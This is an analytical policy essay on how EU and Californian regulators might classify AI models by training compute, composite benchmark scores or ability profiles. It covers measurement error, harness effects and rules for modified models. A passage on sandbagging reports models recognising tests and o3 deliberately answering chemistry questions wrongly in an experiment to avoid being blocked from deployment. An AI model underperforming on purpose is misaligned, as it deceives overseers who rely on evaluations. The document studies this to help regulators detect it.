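Models can pass that ceiling if they have seen the answers. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. It also tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. A rising score may therefore reflect exposure during training more than skill. The proposal makes such exposure hard to avoid because it calls for public questions so that providers can assess themselves, although it also allows the regulator to add hidden test sets.

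Hiding the questions would reduce this problem, but it may not keep a benchmark useful for longer. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between 52 public benchmarks and 8 private ones, though eight is a small sample. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer than crowdsourced ones.

Replacement benchmarks are possible. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* suggests giving up at least one feature of the traditional format, such as text-only questions, easy grading or short tasks, and notes that the resulting benchmarks take more time and money to create. Longer tasks would probably also cost more to run, making the proposal's guideline of $1,000 per benchmark harder to meet.

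Each replacement also changes the composite score. Artificial Analysis averages ten benchmarks in its Intelligence Index, and *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes how it replaced three that the top models had largely mastered with less familiar ones. A regulator who did the same would have to run the reference model on the new benchmarks, recalculate the weights and set a new threshold, and a score of 0.99 from one edition could not be compared with scores from the next. An index like the one in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* can compare models tested on different benchmarks, so a regulator could retire a benchmark without retesting every old model, but providers could no longer calculate their scores by hand.

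## Training compute as the single measure

Developers can calculate training compute from the plan for a training run, whereas a composite score requires a finished model to test. Training compute also has no upper limit, while models reach the top scores on the benchmarks behind a composite score within a few years. However, the evidence on whether training compute is a good measure of capability has become less favourable since the EU chose its threshold.

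### How training compute is counted

The usual estimate for a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. For each token, the model first makes a prediction, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic again. That makes 2 + 4 = 6 operations per parameter per token.

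LLaMA-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta reported training it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP,

or nearly four times the threshold in the AI Act. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* attributes the same figure to the Austrian regulator RTR.

A second method uses the hardware, multiplying the hours of chip time by the chip's top speed and by the share of that speed the developer achieved. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), the Joint Research Centre's report on the subject, describes both methods, as does the annex to the Commission's guidelines. Meta reported 30.84 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which can do about 989 trillion operations per second, and said it achieved 38 to 43% of that speed. This gives 4.2 to 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 10 to 25% above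 the first estimate. Both methods put the model on the same side of the threshold, but a gap of that size could change the result for a model close to it.

For a mixture-of-experts model, N in the formula should count only the parameters used for each token, because the others add no computation. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters gives an estimate of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. An official who used the model's advertised size would get 6.0 × 10^25, six times the threshold, and would wrongly classify the model as above it.

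### The thresholds in law and guidance

The EU and California use three thresholds between them. The last column shows roughly how much H100 time it would take to reach each one at 40% of top speed.

| Training compute | Where it applies | Other conditions | Effect | H100 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above 10^23 FLOP | Commission guidelines, 2025 | Generates language, or images or video from text | Indicates a general-purpose model | 70,000 |
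| Above 10^25 FLOP | AI Act, Article 51 | Model is general-purpose | Presumption of high-impact capabilities | 7 million |
| Above 10^26 operations | California's SB 53 | Developer's annual revenue above $500 million, for the heaviest duties | Frontier model | 70 million |

At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, a training run that just reached each threshold would cost about $140,000, $14 million and $140 million respectively. A well-funded start-up could therefore afford the $14 million run that reaches the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

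The American figure comes from Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from developers of very large models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California used the same number in SB 53 later that year. California's count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and both integer and floating-point operations. Every developer of a model above the threshold has some duties, such as reporting critical safety incidents, but only those with revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act also combines a compute threshold with a test of the developer's size.

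The revenue condition spares small developers the most expensive paperwork, but revenue has little to do with capability. A company with rich investors and no sales could train the world's most capable model and still avoid the heaviest duties under the Californian law.

The EU's lowest threshold comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission considered it infeasible to list the capabilities a general-purpose model must have, and wanted conditions a provider could check easily. Compute suited this purpose because it combines the number of parameters and the amount of training data in one figure. The Commission added the condition about outputs because a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and the Commission says no other type of output allows this to the same extent.

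The Commission's draft set a threshold of 10^22 FLOP, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The Commission explained in a footnote that it raised the threshold because its smaller examples had been research models from universities and non-profits, which it decided were not representative of the models the Act should cover.

The Commission describes 10^23 FLOP as typical for a billion-parameter model trained on a large amount of data. By the formula, such a model would need about 17 trillion training tokens to reach that figure. Meta trained LLaMA-3.2-1B, which has about 1.23 billion parameters, on up to 9 trillion tokens, so its own training took about 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP. Meta also used larger models to train it, which would raise the total if that compute counts. So a model can satisfy a literal reading of Recital 98 and still fail the criterion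 the Commission derived from it.

The guidelines' nine examples of models that are not general-purpose are more revealing than the threshold. Eight were trained with 10^24 FLOP. Two of those, for playing games and modelling weather, fail the output condition. The other six transcribe speech, generate speech, sharpen images, repair images, write songs or produce sound effects. The Commission says that all six meet its criterion, though it isn't obvious that a tool for sharpening images generates images from text. It excludes them because they do only a narrow set of tasks.

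The criterion gives the wrong answer in six of nine examples, and someone has to look at what the model can do. The guidelines contain no test of what a model can do. The Commission says in a footnote that it may consider benchmarks in the future.

The think tank CERRE (2025) objects more broadly that the one-dimensional compute thresholds depart significantly from the technologically neutral approach the Act began with in its definition of AI systems. That description seems right, because the thresholds are based on the assumption that developers will keep improving models mainly by training them for longer. The law will therefore need amending when the technology changes.

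### What the Commission has done since 2025

The guidelines followed a public consultation from 22 April to 22 May 2025. They don't bind providers, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

Changing the 10^25 threshold requires a delegated act, and much discussion of a change has produced no visible result. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that the Commission would brief the member states on its plans in September 2025. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold and giving providers a way to rebut the presumption.

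In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarised an internal Commission note seen by the news service MLex. The note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. It put the criteria for systemic risk on a separate list of "de-prioritised" items, although it was unclear whether that ruled out adopting them in 2026. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to a new threshold by April. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the existing threshold in the following months.

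As of late November, the threshold does not appear to have been amended, and the Commission does not seem to have adopted any capability benchmark for either general-purpose status or high-impact capabilities. This puts providers in an awkward position, because the Commission has been able to enforce the rules with fines since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

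The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests, one about safety and security and the other sent to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. As described there, neither set is about how much compute a model used or how capable it is.

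### Whether compute is early, cheap and hard to hide

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known case for compute in a paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that compute is currently the most suitable metric for finding models that deserve scrutiny, because it correlates with capability and risk, developers can quantify it early, and outsiders can verify it. Erben and colleagues give similar reasons and add that compute tracks cost, so rules based on it fall mainly on companies with large resources. The two papers are not independent, since Heim is an author of both.

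Training compute can be estimated early. Before a company starts pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw data, it has to choose a model size, collect the data and reserve the chips. Erben and colleagues propose that the company notify the regulator when it commits these resources.

The early compute figure covers less of a model's training than it used to. Developers now follow pre-training with a good deal of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. They can wait to see the first results before deciding how much to do. Many also update a model repeatedly after release, which, Erben and colleagues point out, makes it hard to tell a new model from a modified old one.

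Compute is also easy to count, as long as the rules on what to include are clear. Under Recital 111, the total covers pre-training, synthetic data generation (having a model produce training material) and fine-tuning. Erben and colleagues would include all computation that directly contributes to changing the released model's parameters. They acknowledge that the Act's term "cumulative" still needs clarifying for techniques such as distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one.

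Whether a model crosses the threshold can depend on which operations count. In a hypothetical case, a company pre-trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP. During reinforcement learning, the model generates 3 trillion tokens of attempted solutions. Generating a token takes only the prediction step, or 2 operations per parameter, so this adds 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Training on the best third of the attempts adds another 6 × 10^23. The total is 1.02 × 10^25, just above the threshold. If the discarded attempts don't count because they never changed a parameter, the total is 9.8 × 10^24, just below it.

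Such cases will be rare, because most models are far from the threshold. Counting their training compute costs almost nothing, whereas Hobbhahn and colleagues allow up to about $1,000 for a single benchmark.

The claim that compute is hard to underreport needs more qualification. Deliberate underperformance on a test doesn't change the number of chip-hours used to train a model. A regulator could compare the compute estimate based on parameters and tokens with the one based on hardware, and a false declaration would have to be consistent with both. Cloud companies could confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the model. Erben and colleagues also suggest protecting whistleblowers, and monitoring large computing clusters partly to find undeclared training runs.

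These checks depend on access that outsiders mostly lack. Erben and colleagues say that DeepSeek was the only company building reasoning models that had shared detailed information about its training methods or use of compute. A company can also keep its official count low without lying, by arranging its training to do so. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines several ways of doing this, including distillation, expanding an existing model into a larger one, and relying on more computation when people use the model. Compute is therefore hard to understate only if the law defines it properly.

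### How well compute tracks capability

There is good evidence that training compute correlates with capability when developers change the amount of compute and little else, as in the model families that Ruan and colleagues studied. Differences in capability between families are harder to predict from compute because developers also use different data and methods.

Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods halved the compute needed to reach a given level of language modelling performance about every eight months, with a plausible range of roughly 5 to 14 months. If that rate lasted four years, the compute needed would halve six times, and a capability that once took 10^25 FLOP would take about 1.6 × 10^23. A fixed threshold meant to catch that capability would then miss it.

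DeepSeek-V3 scored well above GPT-4o on the composite measure by Hobbhahn and colleagues, although its training took only a third of the compute that triggers the presumption of high-impact capabilities. A regulator who used GPT-4o's score as the threshold would have classified DeepSeek-V3 as having such capabilities, while the compute rule alone would not.

Reinforcement learning further weakens the link between training compute and capability. According to DeepSeek's published figures, turning V3 into the reasoning model R1 took about 5% of the chip-hours used to train V3. That increase would hardly show on a logarithmic scale of compute, but the score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from about 39% to 80%. This kind of training works best in mathematics, so the gain in other subjects was probably smaller.

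LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (February 2025) said that efficiency gains, distillation and reinforcement learning were undermining the compute thresholds. It warned that the EU's code of practice could matter little if models were not classified correctly.

Training compute excludes the compute used to run a model after training. If a model with 100 billion parameters writes 500 tokens in reply to a question, it uses about 10^14 operations. If it first reasons for 50,000 tokens, it uses about 10^16. The second answer may be far better, but the model's training compute is the same in both cases. Training compute therefore can't explain why the same model ranks differently at different reasoning settings.

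A frontier model trained with less compute can outperform one trained with more. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier that year, although GPT-5 is clearly stronger on most tests. OpenAI had apparently concentrated on the later stages of training. The estimate is uncertain because OpenAI publishes no figures, and Epoch AI expected the next generation to use more compute again. Both models very probably exceed 10^25 FLOP, so the EU's presumption would cover both. The example is therefore stronger evidence against using compute to rank the leading models than against using it to identify them.

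### Ability plotted against compute

Burden and colleagues plotted ADeLe ability scores against training compute for the LLaMA models and DeepSeek's distilled models to check the connection directly. They report a general correlation and say that some abilities emerge with less compute than others.

The plot's horizontal axis is labelled from 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP, and the caption gives 6 × N × D as the basis for the estimates, but applying that formula to the developers' published figures gives much higher values. The table leaves out two LLaMA models with added image processing. For the distilled models, it counts the pre-training of the underlying Qwen models, which used up to 18 trillion tokens. The last column is the arithmetic mean of the ability scores.

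| Model | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | 6 × N × D | Mean ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 1.23 | 9 | 6.6 × 10^22 | 1.61 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 3.21 | 9 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.35 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.54 | 18 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.85 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7.6 | 18 | 8.2 × 10^23 | 3.68 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14.8 | 18 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 4.13 |
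| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32.5 | 18 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 4.40 |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | 405 | 15.6 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.73 |

Every model is beyond the last label on the axis, the largest by a factor of nearly 4,000. A roughly thousandfold error, such as entering billions of tokens instead of trillions, would bring the values close to the printed range. But Burden and colleagues don't list the values they used, so the cause is unclear.

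If every point is off by the same factor, the curves have the right shape but the wrong position, and the error would not undermine the claim of a general correlation. But a regulator could not read a threshold off the plot, because almost every model on it would appear to be below 10^23 FLOP and so outside the Commission's criterion. Burden and colleagues also plot the abilities against parameter count. That plot is safer to use because its axis matches the models' published sizes.

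The corrected figures support compute as a measure within each model family, where more compute always goes with a higher mean score, but not across families. The distilled 32B model scores 0.67 levels higher than LLaMA-3.1-405B with about 1/11 of the compute, and the distilled 7B model nearly equals LLaMA-3.1-405B with about 1/46.

This comparison somewhat favors the distilled models, because they learned from R1, whose base model took another 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Adding all of that to the 32B model's compute gives about 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still less than a fifth of LLaMA-3.1-405B's total and below the EU threshold. The means also leave out knowledge, where the large model would probably narrow the gap.

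Compute and ability scores also lead to conflicting legal classifications. Six of the seven models exceed 10^23 FLOP and can generate text, so they meet the Commission's criterion for general-purpose models. Only two reach the mean ability score of 4.0 that Burden and colleagues prefer. The conflict is sharpest for LLaMA-3.1-405B, which is presumed from its compute to rank with the most advanced general-purpose models but would not count as general-purpose under the 4.0 threshold. That threshold is probably a bigger problem here than the compute rule.

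### Compute as a first screen and as a final test

Training compute works best for choosing which models to examine more closely. Heim and Koessler recommend it as an initial filter but advise against using it alone to decide what a developer must do about risk. Erben and colleagues would use it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, not to track a fixed level of capability over time.

The choice between those two aims also determines whether the threshold should rise or fall. If the aim is to single out the most advanced models, the threshold has to rise as companies buy more chips, which France and Germany favour. Catching every model with a certain dangerous ability would instead require lowering the threshold as training methods improve, and within a few years it would cover many harmless models that small companies can afford to train. The Act's wording supports the first aim,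 and therefore a rising threshold.

A rising threshold would miss more of the efficient models, and these misses would probably be harder to correct than false alarms. Providers above the threshold have to notify the Commission, which can then examine the model, but the Commission may never learn of a model below it, even one that performs like DeepSeek-V3. Setting the threshold somewhat below the compute of the weakest model the regulator wants to catch would help. The additional notifications would be little burden if providers of weak models could leave the category quickly by showing what their models can do.

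A provider can't use training compute to rebut a presumption that is based on training compute. LLaMA-3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, and that figure won't change as newer models surpass it. If the threshold stays at 10^25, the law will continue to presume that LLaMA-3.1-405B matches the most advanced models in existence.

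## Testing conditions, gaming and the updating of thresholds

A model's training compute is fixed once training ends, but its score on a test depends on the test conditions. Before a score can have legal effect, the regulator has to specify those conditions, decide how to treat scores close to the threshold, and guard against manipulation.

### What has to be fixed before the test

Hobbhahn and colleagues specify how to test models for their composite score. On the four question benchmarks, the model gets no worked examples and reasons step by step before answering. The tester uses a temperature of 1, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its next word. The tester runs MMLU-Pro once and averages three runs for each of the other three benchmarks. For agent tasks, the model gets a command line, a Python interpreter and a tool for editing files.

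The procedure does not specify a token limit, although a limit that was too low ruined the paper's own run of DeepSeek-R1. Nor does it specify the reasoning effort, a setting on many newer models that controls how much they reason before answering. A provider could follow every instruction and still get quite different scores by changing these settings.

Under the four-domain protocol for general-purpose status, every model would have the same tools and no human help during the test, because a score reflects both the model and its tools. Hobbhahn and colleagues add that agent tools needn't be the best available, because the regulator only has to compare models with one another. That is true only if mediocre tools limit every model's performance about equally.

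### The same model under two set-ups

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games of the benchmark ARC-AGI-3, and 38.3% after OpenAI changed two settings. The games are unfamiliar puzzles whose rules the player has to work out, and the score compares the number of moves the model makes with the number people make. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the low score to the official harness, the software that connects the model to the games. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them. With these changes, the model also produced about a sixth as much output.

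A developer has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, later measured a similar effect. The table, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives a newer model's scores on games that are not fully public, with the cost of each run to the nearest $1,000. The Standard harness is the same for all companies and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features for keeping reasoning and summarising long conversations.

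| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

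If the legal threshold were 70%, the choice of harness alone would decide whether the model reached it. The harness also changes how much the other conditions matter. Changing the reasoning effort moves the score by 45 points with the Standard harness and by about 3 with the Provider Adapter. A spending limit of $25,000 would have allowed every run with the Provider Adapter but none with the Standard harness.

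Using different harnesses also distorts comparisons between models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how press coverage, including TNW's own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol scored 7.8% on the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%.

ARC Prize now publishes results from both a common harness and the provider's own, because the first is fairer for ranking models and the second shows what a model can do with the features designed for it. For high-impact capabilities, a regulator should probably run both and use the higher score, provided that customers can get the same features. A harness that discards a model's reasoning tests a product that hardly anyone uses. ARC Prize treats outside tools separately. It also tested Astra in a set-up where the model could write and run code, and attributes those results to the model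 and its tools combined.

### Error near the threshold

Scores vary by chance even when the conditions are fixed. If a model's true success rate is p and a test has n independent items, the typical size of the chance error is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n).

With 200 items and a true rate of 50%, the standard error is √(0.25 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. Suppose the threshold is answering half the items correctly. The table shows how often a model would reach it, and how that changes if the regulator requires 112 correct answers instead of 100 or uses four times as many items.

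| True success rate | At least 100 of 200 | At least 112 of 200 | At least 400 of 800 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45% | 9% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| 47% | 22% | Under 1% | 5% |
| 50% | 53% | 5% | 51% |
| 53% | 82% | 22% | 96% |
| 55% | 93% | 42% | Over 99% |
| 60% | Over 99% | 89% | Over 99% |

The margin of 12 items protects providers from incurring extra duties by chance, but it also means that a model with a true rate of 55% will avoid those duties more often than not. A margin in the other direction would have the opposite effect. Only adding items reduces both kinds of error, and this gets expensive because a standard error of one point requires 2,500 items. A reasonable compromise is to give every model the short test and give the long one only to those that score between about 44% and 56%.

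Repeating the same 200 items improves the precision of a score less than adding new ones, because those items may happen to suit the model. If a model has a 90% chance of success on half of all possible items and a 10% chance on the other half, the standard error of its score on 200 items is 3.5 percentage points for one run and 3.1 for the average of three. Further runs could not bring it below 2.8, but a single run on 800 different items would reduce it to 1.8.

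The regulator also has to fix the number of runs in advance and count all of them. A model with a true rate of 53% has an 18% chance of scoring below the threshold on a single test of 200 new items. If its provider could run five such tests and submit the lowest score, the provider would have a 63% chance of avoiding the duties.

Ability scores have the same problem. On a curve that falls by 25 points from one demand level to the next, an error of 3.5 points moves the score by 0.14 levels. GPT-4o's mean ability missed the suggested threshold of 4.0 by less than that, 0.10, although a mean over four domains is more precise than a single domain's score.

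### Leaked items, weak elicitation and sandbagging

Random errors shrink as the test gets longer, but systematic errors don't. Contamination, in which test items leak into the training data, makes a score too high. Weak elicitation makes it too low, usually by accident, as with GPT-5.6 Sol. Sandbagging also makes it too low, but deliberately, through the developer's choice or the model's own behaviour.

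A provider that wants to avoid extra duties can gain from contamination in the reference model, but not from contamination in its own. If the reference model learned some of the test answers in training, its score sets the threshold too high, and an equally able model with clean training data falls below it.

Hidden test sets are the main safeguard against contamination, and they also expose a developer who has trained a model to fail the public items. A gap between public and hidden scores is good evidence of either only if the two sets are equally hard. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8%, apparently on the restricted ones, but the restricted games may just be harder.

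Testers can also reword the items or change their format. A model that has memorised an item will tend to do worse on the new version, while a model trained to fail that item may do better. Some models are sensitive to wording, so a drop in the score is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the items leaked into the training data.

The four-domain protocol calls for both public datasets and restricted access to test sets. The same items can't satisfy both requirements, but a regulator could publish a practice set and keep a second set of matched difficulty hidden.

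Hobbhahn and colleagues rely partly on the authority's own runs to counter weak elicitation and sandbagging. If the authority gets a substantially better result with the methods the provider says it used, the authority's result takes precedence. This catches a provider that misreports its score, but not one that openly uses poor methods. For example, an authority that repeated the official ARC-AGI-3 set-up for GPT-5.6 Sol would have got about 13% again. The rule would work better if the authority could also try other settings.

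Hobbhahn and colleagues would ban training on the test items, whether to raise or lower the score, and rely on statistical analysis and whistleblowers to detect it. Statistics can reveal an odd pattern of failures, but an employee is more likely to know whether it was intentional. They also expect reputation to deter sandbagging, because a low score makes a model look weak to customers. This deterrent is weaker if a provider can give the authority a low score while advertising good results on other benchmarks. The authority could ask for every score the provider has published and check whether any are inconsistent with the one it received.

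Sandbagging by the model itself is harder to deal with. Researchers reported in 2025 that leading models could distinguish test transcripts from ordinary use at rates well above chance, though less reliably than people could. Safety reviews in early 2026 described this ability as increasingly common. In a constructed 2025 experiment, OpenAI's o3 read that a high chemistry score could prevent its deployment and deliberately got some questions wrong. A public legal threshold could give a model similar information.

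A model can easily recognise a competition mathematics problem as a test and still try to solve it, so this evidence doesn't mean that ordinary benchmark scores are generally too low. But keeping test items hidden doesn't prevent a model from withholding ability if it recognises tests by their style. Testers may be able to bring out the withheld ability by briefly training the model on similar tasks, but this requires more access than an ordinary customer has.

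### Modified models

A score applies to one version of a model, but developers keep changing their models. Other companies also fine-tune them, or train them further for a particular purpose. Regulators therefore have to decide when a modified model is different enough to count as a new one.

Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, would base the decision at least partly on changes in behaviour. Their preferred measure is the distance between the ability profiles before and after the change. They add up the absolute differences over the four domains:

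distance = |a₁ − a₂| + |b₁ − b₂| + |c₁ − c₂| + |d₁ − d₂|.

If a model's scores go from 4.0, 4.0, 3.5 and 3.5 to 4.4, 4.0, 3.5 and 3.1, the distance is 0.4 + 0 + 0 + 0.4 = 0.8. Taking only the largest difference would give 0.4. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the sum because successive changes in the same direction add up, so a developer can't hide a large change by splitting it into small steps.

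Measurement error always adds to this distance, because absolute differences can't cancel out. If each ability score has a standard error of 0.1, two tests of an unchanged model will differ by about 0.45 on average, so any threshold would have to be well above that.

The four domains also leave out knowledge. Fine-tuning a model on weapons chemistry could make it much riskier while hardly changing its attention, comprehension, abstraction or reasoning. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect that using four domains instead of the full list would reduce sensitivity only slightly. This seems optimistic, because companies often fine-tune a model to teach it about a specialised field.

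Their other direct measure compares answers to individual multiple-choice items. Two models can have the same profile but succeed on different questions, and an item-level comparison would pick this up. They suggest CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement), a measure by Goel and colleagues (2025):

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the average chance that the two models would choose the same option, given the probabilities they assign to each. Expected agreement is the figure for two unrelated models that are equally good at the test. Suppose the questions have four options and both models give the correct one a probability of 80% on average. Expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 = 0.653. If observed agreement is 0.90, CAPA is 0.71.

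CAPA can give two identical models a score of 0, the value for unrelated models. For example, a model that assigns exactly 80% probability to the correct option on every question, and splits the rest evenly among the other options, has an observed agreement of only 0.653 with a perfect copy of itself, and so a CAPA of 0. A regulator would have to score the modified model against the original and compare the result with the original's score against itself, or use the simpler version of CAPA that considers only the option each model picks.

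Testing every modification is a burden, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider proxies such as cost, compute and the amount of new data. They conclude that only experiments can show whether a proxy predicts the change in behaviour. For quantisation, which stores a model's parameters with less numerical precision, they would test several models at several levels of quantisation and measure how much each profile changes. They set no threshold for either testing or proxies because they regard that as a policy choice.

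The Commission chose compute as its proxy. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For LLaMA-3.1-405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the systemic-risk threshold for a whole model. An outside company that turned DeepSeek-V3 into R1 would have used far less than a third of V3's training compute, so it would not have become a provider, despite the large gain in mathematics.

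A company that modifies a model may not know how much compute training the original took. For this case, Slaughter and May's note *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes a fallback limit of a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models. If Meta had kept its figures secret, the limit for modifying LLaMA-3.1-405B would have been 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the current limit, and another company could have become a provider by using much less compute.

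The new provider normally has duties only for the modification, such as documenting the changes and the added training data. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* from artificialintelligenceact.eu notes an exception for models with systemic risk, where the new provider takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notification.

The one-third rule doesn't apply to the original provider. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that later development by that provider, or on its behalf, is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. The provider therefore doesn't have to start again after every update, but an old capability score can stay attached to a much stronger model. The profile distance could trigger retesting even if the model legally remains the same.

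### Replacing items and revising thresholds

Test items become less useful as models master them or their answers leak. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that a group of experts from several disciplines recommend benchmarks and create them where necessary. The regulator would revise the benchmarks, the threshold and the test instructions every six months.

The EU is also funding new benchmarks and assessment techniques, including ways to elicit capabilities, through a research call described in CORDIS's *Assessment methodologies for General Purpose AI capabilities and risks*. Projects will make their benchmarks available to model providers, so these could be useful for self-assessment but not as hidden tests, which someone else would have to write.

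When a test's items are replaced, old and new scores can't be compared unless some models take both versions. If the threshold on the old test is 50% and several models near it score eight points lower on the new test, the equivalent threshold is about 42%. Linking tests this way introduces error each time. If each link has a standard error of 2 points, four revisions in two years produce a combined standard error of √4 × 2 = 4 points, which is more than the sampling error of a 200-item test.

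Linking each edition directly to the first would stop the errors from accumulating, as long as the old models are still available and the first test isn't too easy. Developers withdraw old models, so the authority would need to keep copies or use models whose parameters anyone can download. ADeLe needs no linking models, because the same rubrics can grade new items, but it does need a consistent grader. When GPT-4o is no longer available, testers should have its successor regrade a sample of old items and check that the levels haven't shifted.

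Frequent revision also makes it harder for companies to plan. A provider may start training a model when one threshold applies and release it when another does. If the threshold only rises, a model below it stays exempt, and companies are mainly unsure how long the duties for stronger models will last. Replacing benchmarks is more disruptive because a model's relative score can rise or fall.

A six-month cycle would fit badly with EU procedure if each revision needed a delegated act. Under Article 97 of the AI Act, the European Parliament and the Council have three months to object to such an act and can extend this period by another three. Guidelines are quicker to change but offer less certainty. The European Commission says its guidelines provide legal certainty, but adds that a case-by-case assessment will always be necessary.

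The authority could replace test items whenever necessary but change the threshold only once a year, publishing the linking calculations in advance. It could also let providers rely on the edition of the test in force when they commit to a large training run. Some models would then be assessed with an outdated test, so this guarantee should expire after about a year, and the Commission should still be able to designate a model whose capabilities turn out to match the frontier.

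## Whether regulators should use one measure or several

Training compute, a composite score and an ability profile can lead to different conclusions about the same model. A regulator has to decide whether to rely on one or combine them, and what to do when the results conflict. Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B is a useful test case because published figures exist for all three.

### One model under three instruments

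*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training compute, which matches the estimate from parameters and tokens. The table compares this figure with the model's other two results.

| Instrument | Legal question | Result | Threshold | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | Does the law presume high-impact capabilities? | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP, in force | Yes |
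| Composite score | Does the model match the most advanced ones? | 0.523 | 0.993, GPT-4o's score, as an example | No |
| Mean ability | Is the model general-purpose? | 3.73 | 4.0, the level Burden and colleagues prefer | No |

Compute and the composite score both bear on high-impact capabilities, so they conflict directly. The ability score is about general-purpose status, but it also conflicts with the compute presumption, because a model must be general-purpose to be among the most advanced general-purpose models. GPT-4o, which sets the standard for high-impact capabilities in the example, has a mean ability of 3.90, so it would not count as general-purpose either. Lowering the ability threshold to 3.5 would remove this contradiction for both models, but compute and the composite score would still conflict.

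How serious that conflict is depends on who ran the tests. Hobbhahn and colleagues recorded 35.9% for LLaMA-3.1-405B on GPQA-diamond and 82.9% on HumanEval, whereas Meta reports 51.1% on GPQA and 89.0% on HumanEval. If Meta's figures replace Hobbhahn and colleagues' figures wherever possible, the printed formula gives LLaMA-3.1-405B about 1.13, above the example threshold. Meta's table also has a higher GPQA figure for GPT-4o, which raises that model's score to about 1.31. LLaMA-3.1-405B still comes second, but the gap shrinks from 0.47 to 0.18. The comparison is rough, because Meta doesn't specify in its summary table which set of GPQA questions it used.

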